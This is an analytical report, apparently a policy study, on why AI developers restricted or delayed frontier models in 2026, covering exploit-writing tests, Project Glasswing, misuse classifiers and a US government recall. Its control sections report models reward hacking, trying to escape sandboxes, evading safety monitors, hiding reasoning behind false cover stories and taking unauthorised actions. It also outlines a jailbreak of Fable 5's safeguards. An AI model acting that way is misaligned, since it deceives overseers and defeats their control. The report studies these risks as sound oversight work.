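The third test measured whether the model could exploit flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, then fixed, but it had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave the model 250 tries, five at each of 50 groups of crashes, to write an attack that would run the attacker's own code and copy a secret file. The target was the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an attack can reach) and other defences that protect the real browser.

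Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working attacks and got partial control another 29 times. Almost all the successes used the same two flaws, whichever crashes the model had started from, so it was very reliable at spotting the weakest points. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both tests, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 used only one and did so unreliably.

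Outside testers put an early version into simulated computer networks. It was the first model to complete one of their attacks from start to finish. It also completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But these networks had weak security and nobody defending them. The model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers considered their results a minimum estimate of its ability, because the model was still improving when it reached their token limit.

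Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, and could turn software flaws into attacks far more reliably than any earlier Anthropic model. It also reduced the skill an attacker needed. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to build exploits as a primary reason for restricting its release.

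### A decision outside the safety framework

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required the decision. Under the policy, the company had reviewed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, but not from hacking, and had judged the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic's managers used their own judgement, whereas similar test results at OpenAI could have triggered a rule, because its framework has thresholds for cybersecurity.

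The footnote makes it easier to believe that Anthropic was worried, because no rule forced it to give up the sales. But without a rule, outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision or predicting when Anthropic would reverse it. The company wrote that the model's hacking skills were "largely" the reason, which leaves room for others, including how expensive the model was to run. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a draft announcement accidentally made public two weeks before the launch already warned of models whose attacks would outpace defenders. Anthropic therefore had not invented the reason at the last minute, although it had written the draft for the public too.

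### Project Glasswing and the pace of repair

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them with misuse classifiers but did not let the classifiers block anything, because defenders needed to write test attacks.

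Companies that could repair their own code had impressive early results. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. Across all severities, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

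In May, Anthropic could fairly answer that most maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for making a repair. That explanation was weaker nearly five months after the launch, when Garrity (2026) published *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic had 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 appeared in its public ledger and 202 were marked there as fixed. Its dashboard listed 421 as patched, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger, but even that is less than 2% of the findings. Some of the rest may matter little. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

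On these figures, Glasswing met the condition for a successful head start far better in large companies than in open-source software, which had too few people to check reports and write patches. Keeping the model from the public for longer would give those people more time, but it wouldn't make them work faster.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier noted how little had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. The company has a good reason to keep some of that data private, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial remedy, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash reveals nothing about a document but lets people check later that nobody has changed it. The hashes can prove that Anthropic had particular reports in April, but not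 that the thousands of other findings were as serious as the company believed.

### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two are the same trained model with different safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. This let Anthropic sell the ability it had been withholding without giving everyone full access to it.

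Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 for hacking, biology, chemistry and apparent attempts at distillation. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and Anthropic tells the user. Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to offer selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the hacking ones still in place. Anthropic could therefore use a single set of weights and decide separately who got access to each dangerous skill.

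Anthropic said that these safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted that they were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught harmless requests, which it accepted in order to release the model sooner. It also said that Opus 4.8 would handle most biology and chemistry questions for the time being. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any topic, and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

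On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model of this kind. It released one, Fable 5, 18 days later with new classifiers. The timing fits its stated reason for holding back Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 also cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so cheaper serving may have played a part. A US government order in June temporarily took both models off the market.

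Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a test of scientific work, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and the gap comes from tasks that trigger the safeguards. The public therefore gets nearly the full model for most purposes.

### How a misuse classifier can hold up a release

A developer builds a misuse classifier by training a separate system to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using examples of both. The classifier scores how likely each new request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the developer has chosen, the developer blocks the request, sends it to a weaker model or alerts a person.

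For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted hacking requests into three groups. Some, such as writing a computer worm, have almost no innocent use. Others, such as developing exploits, have some innocent uses but a high risk of harm. The rest, such as looking for vulnerabilities, are usually innocent. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block requests for worms and most requests for exploits. Even a very good classifier will make mistakes, because an engineer and an attacker can use the same words. Anthropic tells them apart by checking who they are, so it needs a vetted programme alongside the public product.

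Malicious requests are also rare, so even a low rate of false alarms is a big problem. Suppose a model receives a billion requests, of which 10,000 are malicious. A classifier that detects 99% of the malicious ones catches 9,900 and misses 100. If it also gives a false alarm on 0.5% of innocent requests, it flags about 5 million of them, and only about one in 500 flagged requests is malicious. Having people spend a minute checking each flagged request would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people.

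The developer can change the score at which the classifier acts, but this only exchanges one kind of error for the other:

| Illustrative setting | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests missed | Innocent requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 9,900 | 100 | about 5 million |
| Stricter: 99.9% detection, 5% false alarms | 9,990 | 10 | about 50 million |
| Looser: 90% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9,000 | 1,000 | about 100,000 |

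The number of harmful requests missed also understates the danger, because an attacker can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore look for suspicious patterns across many requests. To do this, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their traffic on its most capable models for 30 days.

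In the decision rule from earlier in this report, missed attacks increase expected harm (H), while false alarms drive away customers and reduce revenue (R). A developer with a poor classifier has to either miss more attacks or block more legitimate requests. A better classifier would reduce both errors, which gives the developer more reason to wait for one. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model means false alarms drive away fewer customers, since they still get an answer. This helps explain how Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with classifiers it considered too strict.

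### The pause on general release

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that models already on sale stay available.

Classifiers good enough for Fable 5.2 are not good enough for its successor, because the more damage a model could help an attacker do, the fewer attacks its classifiers can be allowed to miss. If a new model doubled the harm from each successful attack, its classifiers would have to let through half as many attacks to keep expected harm the same. A developer whose models improve faster than its classifiers will eventually have to delay a release.

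Amodei also had a political purpose. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants legislation to stop developers from deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In his essay, he presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that it believes in such principles.

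Anthropic stated its condition in advance, so outsiders can check the next launch against it. But Anthropic itself will decide when its classifiers have improved enough, and it has already launched Fable 5 with imperfect ones.

### Rivals and defenders without access

The marginal-risk argument applies to Mythos Preview too. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reported that some open models were already about as good as Mythos at finding flaws. Schneier denied that Mythos was better at this than other models. If they are right, Anthropic's restriction mostly inconvenienced honest users.

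Anthropic's best reply is that its main worry was always the model's ability to exploit flaws, rather than to find them. Carlini and colleagues agreed that public models were very good at finding flaws, and even advised defenders to start using those models at once. But they considered Mythos Preview exceptional at turning flaws into attacks, and the Firefox results support them, at least compared with Anthropic's own earlier models. This reply will hold only until other developers' models catch up, which Anthropic itself expected soon. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, also expected the ability to spread quickly, and saw this as a reason to give the software industry time to prepare. That argument for restriction will be much weaker once someone publishes the weights of a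 model that is equally good at building exploits.

Vetted access also favours large firms. Glasswing's launch partners included the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, so a small competitor had to use weaker models. Repairs to widely used software partly make up for this, because they protect everyone who runs the software, including small businesses outside Glasswing. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and now lets security teams and life scientists apply for access to its Mythos models.

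The developer can't keep widening access without defeating the purpose of restricting it. Suppose each vetted organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting the model reach someone who would misuse it. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 18% with 200. A cautious developer would therefore start with the organisations whose repairs protect the most people, and these are usually large. That order is reasonable for security, but for months it gave the first partners a better tool than their smaller competitors had.

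## Doubts about whether the model can be controlled

Misuse classifiers and vetted access protect against people who want to do harm, but they do little about a model that does harm nobody asked for. A customer might tell an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) to speed up a database, and the agent might switch off the security checks that were slowing the database down. In its September statement on Astra, OpenAI treated this danger as separate from misuse and pointed out that it exists during internal development as well as after release.

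Developers have two defences against harmful behaviour by a model. Alignment is how far the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Control means monitoring the model and limiting what it can reach, so that a bad action fails even if the model attempts it. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, but a developer has reason to hold a model back when it is unsure of both.

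### Risk in public and in-house

Releasing a model gives it many more chances to go wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model takes a seriously harmful unauthorised action once in every 10 million tasks. If staff give it a million tasks a month, the developer can expect one such incident about every ten months. If customers give it a billion tasks a month, the developer can expect about 100 incidents a month. Customers will also connect the model to systems that the developer has never seen and cannot monitor.

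An internal incident could do far more damage, though, because of the work the model does inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists "privileged tasks" that developers give their own models, such as research, generating training data, safety evaluation and maintaining the company's core systems. A misaligned model doing these tasks could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or poison the data used to train its successor. If the average internal incident in the example cost $10 million and the average customer incident $10,000, each kind would cost an expected $1 million a month, so keeping the model in-house would remove only half of the expected harm.

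Expected harm (H) in the earlier decision rule should therefore include only the harm that release would add. The harm a model could do in-house is a reason to limit how staff use it, or not to train it at all. This is why doubts about control have led developers to pause training as well as delay launches.

### Why good behaviour is hard to verify

Developers can accidentally teach a model to misbehave. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on scored tasks. If the scoring has a loophole, training rewards the model for exploiting it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how this happened to Mythos Preview in February. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of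 training and restarted from an earlier saved version.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its main models' environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of those environments for loopholes, broken tasks or other faults.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit, to see how much damage such faults could do. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can make a model dangerous well beyond the tasks on which it learned to cheat. It cannot show how much reward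 hacking contributed to any real incident, and Anthropic does not think it was the only cause.

OpenAI tested whether models given extremely hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in normal use, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never did, which is encouraging, but a model might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

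Developers try to guard against misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what produces the model's behaviour. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while still misbehaving. Anthropic works hard to avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, but found that some of its training runs had done so by accident.

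### The Axios report

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The story drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

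Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal under debate was to deploy future frontier models only internally, though outsiders might still benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Several employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed the sources' description of the models.

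Two dozen sources across two rival companies are too many to be just a few people with a grievance, so their accounts are good evidence that the debate is real and the worry fairly widespread. The accounts don't show what share of the staff agrees, because alarmed employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Readers also can't tell which sources had seen test results, and some who described the debate worked outside the two companies. "Difficult to control" could mean that a model occasionally ignores an instruction or that it actively resists its supervisors, and these would justify very different decisions.

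Mills also does not name a finished model that either company has decided never to release. The best named example is still GPT-6.1 Astra, whose October launch OpenAI cancelled after the model did badly in alignment tests. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 two weeks before the Axios story, so any fears among its employees had not stopped the company from launching new models that month.

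### Pauses in training and internal use

The companies' own documents are stronger evidence, although they record more pauses in training than decisions to withhold a trained model. In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during testing.

After its incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, while it ran smaller experiments to check how the models behaved. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the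 activity.

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also stopped outside groups from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, with a new classifier that could block an attempted escape. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company had earlier argued that it would have no immediate need to pause over advancing capabilities as long as it followed its own safety rules.

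A developer can also hold a trained model back from its own staff. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before the company opened an early version to wide internal use in February. A review that short can include many automated tests, but it can hardly show how a model behaves over weeks of real work. Amodei disclosed a more substantial case in November, writing in a passage quoted by Johnson that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited the model's use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

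This delay in giving employees access is unusually direct evidence of doubts about control, because neither fear of misuse by customers nor the cost of serving the public is a reason to keep a model from employees. But Amodei did not name the model or say how long the restriction lasted, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has lifted it or what changed before it did.

The table adds the 14-day wait and the six-week pretraining delay from the same essay.

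| Step | What the developer held back |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, February | A trained model, from wide use by staff |
| OpenAI's two-week pause and longer hold on its largest run, summer | Training |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier environments, summer | Training |
| Anthropic's pause in hacking tests, summer | Unreleased models, from testers |
| Anthropic's delay to full internal deployment, disclosed in November | A trained model, from wide use by staff |
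| Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced in November | A trained model, from capabilities research |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, November to January | Training |

A pause in training can delay a launch, as it did for Astra, but none of these steps is a decision to withhold a finished model permanently. Anthropic's separate pause on general release concerned misuse classifiers, so it is mainly an example of delay caused by fear of misuse.

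### How much the delays achieve

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial", according to Lotz, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The estimate of two to three days by Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, is for how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. Anthropic could lose weeks of its lead in launching a model with little change to the date when someone builds a dangerous one.

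Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much of the lost time Anthropic's smaller experiments can make up. Amodei wrote in a footnote that Rojas quotes that they would recover "some (but far from all)" of it, while Lifland's model implies that they would recover nearly all.

Under the same model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept to it, because it applies each time a new model advances the frontier, while the pretraining delay happens only once. The wait would slow the automation of AI research and also delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants legislation to set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay automated AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, assuming the requirement began in January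 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

A delay could be worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous models arrive, provided it leaves developers better prepared. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Discussing OpenAI's summer pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner similarly argues that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whatever the length of the delay.

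The value of six weeks of extra work depends on how hard alignment is. If Anthropic needs only a better monitor and tighter security, six weeks may be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. If he is right, the delay is useful mainly as practice and as a signal to others.

### The case against internal-only use

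Keeping future models in-house would avoid the hundred incidents a month in the earlier example, but some researchers fear that it would make the remaining ones harder to notice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly automate its research with a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model could gain access and computing resources through this work. The second is that rapid progress inside a company could give it enormous power before the public or government knew, and so threaten democratic institutions.

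Both dangers are hypothetical. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public evidence on whether companies used internal models with minimal scrutiny, and that lack of evidence is part of their complaint. Customers, academics and rival companies can examine a model on public sale, and some have an incentive to publicise its faults. A company's employees are fewer, share many assumptions and may own stock in the company.

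Developers miss some weaknesses in their own safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found weaknesses in unpublished classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

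Those examples also support the best reply to the objection, that outsiders can examine an internal model without a public release. Anthropic now gives evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want developers to go further and report regularly on what their internal models can do, what they use them for, how they guard against failures and who oversees the work. Developers could publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside groups. Some secrecy would be legitimate, because news that a company was devoting far more computing to its internal models could lead rivals to do the same, and details of its monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it.

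So far, the law requires much less. California requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice calls for them to describe how they use a model in development. Neither specifies what developers must disclose about internal deployments or what they must make public.

Public release alone would not show outsiders how the version used inside the company, which may have fewer safeguards, behaves when it has access to training code. Customers get a model with safeguards and use it for their own tasks. A developer could release every model promptly and still supervise its internal use badly.

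### Learning through release

Some people would prefer that developers release models gradually and learn from what happens. After the attack on his company, Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue argued that AI safety "will be solved in the open", with defenders everywhere having access to AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The attack gave him a reason to want more restriction, but his company hosts other people's AI models, so he also has a commercial interest in openness.

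The argument is strongest for rare faults. In the earlier example, staff who gave the model a million tasks in a month would have only about a 10% chance of seeing its one-in-10-million failure that month. If the developer gave access to selected customers who ran 50 million tasks, the failure would almost certainly appear, happening five times on average. General release would produce it about 100 times. A limited release would therefore reveal the fault almost as reliably as a general one, with a twentieth of the damage.

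A serious weakness of gradual release is that people discover a model's faults by being harmed by them. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a deleted file that someone can restore, but not if a single failure could let the model copy itself beyond anyone's reach. Gradual release also assumes that a model's early behaviour is a fair guide to its later behaviour. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such a model might behave well with a few closely watched customers and cause trouble only once it was widely used.

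Developers can learn from their own staff's use before releasing a model, as OpenAI did with its monitor for Astra. Staff use is much less varied than public use, but the company can stop it quickly and bears more of the harm when something goes wrong.

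## Government orders and review before release

In the cases so far, developers chose to hold a model back, but a government can also block a release or persuade a developer to wait. It can order a company to stop offering a model, or impose export controls, which forbid the company to supply a technology to foreigners without a licence. It can require a test before launch, or request one without saying what would happen if the company refused. A developer that is unsure what a country's laws require may also decide not to release a model there, even without an order.

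### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and put Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, on public sale. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people close to the matter cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

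Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Friday 12 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials, though he reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it probably did not intend to damage the company.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

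The order concerned foreigners, but it also led to Americans losing access to the commercial model three days after its launch. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended. The suspension was possible only because Anthropic had not published the model's weights.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought export controls were poorly suited to the purpose because they cut off allied governments when they should be using the models for cyberdefence. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, and said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens.

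### The alleged weakness

As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials at first offered Anthropic only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the Amazon technique had bypassed only that margin.

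These results are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have done with a harder target. Any capable model can exploit an easy flaw, so exploiting one doesn't show whether the same wording would also have unlocked the abilities that set Fable 5 apart. Anthropic was confident that it would not. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous, unconfirmed reports that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos this way, which would explain their hurry.

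Anthropic's larger objection was that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but narrow jailbreaks work against every developer's safeguards, and Anthropic suspected that nobody could yet prevent them all. If one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, a government could recall every model. Toner agreed that developers cannot fully fix jailbreaks, and said officials should expect similar abilities in Google's models and in OpenAI's, which the order did not cover.

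The objection is valid against a rule that a model must have no jailbreaks. The government eventually required much less, letting Fable 5 return once Anthropic had dealt with the reported technique, though other jailbreaks surely remained. Developers can meet that standard, but it could still keep a model off the market for long periods. If researchers reported one such jailbreak a month and each led to another 18-day suspension, customers would be without the model 60% of the time.

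Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### How access returned

Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington that weekend, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Wingrove and Metz (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because officials could approve its users by name.

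The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. According to The Next Web, Anthropic promised in exchange to monitor and address security risks, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and some customers complained after the relaunch that the model had become worse. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it harder to see why the old safeguards justified a recall.

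A US official had said early on that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute, and the model's release soon after the fix supports the view that the government acted for security reasons. But Anthropic made its other commitments in the same two weeks, so the timing cannot show which of these steps mattered. A political grudge is another possible explanation. The Pentagon had earlier declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two episodes. The administration denied any connection, and it sought limits on an OpenAI model later that month, which makes a grudge less convincing.

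For later launches, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to any model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security. The partners could test the model and its safeguards alongside Anthropic's staff before broad release. The company also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. A shared scale might help developers avoid another sudden recall, but officials would not have to follow it.

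### Voluntary review before launch

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

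Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, whom it would choose with the government. General release would follow the partners' stage, and the order doesn't set how long that stage lasts. A developer that used the whole process could therefore wait well over a month, unless it did its own testing at the same time.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. This does not limit the government's other powers, so ten days later the Commerce Department could still use export controls to force a model off the market.

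Some developers had already agreed to federal testing. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment, after earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

### GPT-5.6's limited launch

OpenAI finished its next models before the framework existed. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the first release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

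On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to Sol, Terra and Luna, the three versions of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts this more mildly, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company had judged that even Sol, the strongest version, was below the Critical level in its own safety framework.

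CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got the models on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners did. OpenAI also used the preview to check whether its safeguards obstructed honest users, so the government's request may not explain the whole delay.

Accounts differ on how the restriction ended. Quartz (2026) reported that a source told Axios the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and that Altman described an approval process involving Lutnick. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official responded that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

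OpenAI appears to have limited GPT-5.6's launch at the government's request, and no public document shows that the law required it to. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best model off the market with 90 minutes' notice, and it could not be sure what would happen if it refused.

### How voluntary the review is

A developer that fears a compulsory recall can have good reason to accept a voluntary review. Suppose, hypothetically, that a 30-day review would cost it $100 million in lost sales and a sudden recall after launch would cost $500 million. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a recall by more than 20 percentage points. If the government has recently recalled a model, that condition is easier to meet, even if the rules stay the same. However, Fable 5's history weakens the incentive, because federal testing before its launch did not prevent the recall.

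The White House said it had finished the framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. White House officials declined to disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished by mid-October. Conner (2026) called the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*.

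Because of this secrecy, outsiders don't know which models the federal review covers, so they can't tell how much of a delay comes from the review and how much from the developer's own testing. A smaller developer outside the talks may not know whether its next model will be covered.

### A model withheld from Europe

Legal uncertainty can keep a model out of a region even when no regulator has asked the developer to withhold it. In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the European Union, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. The dispute was mainly about data-protection law. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, had asked the company to delay its plan to train models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe.

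The Irish commission responded by welcoming Meta's decision to pause the training and promising further talks. The commission had objected to a use of data, and Meta itself decided to withhold the model. Meta still planned to offer the model in Britain, where the data-protection law is almost the same, so its complaint was more about how EU regulators applied the law than about the law's text.

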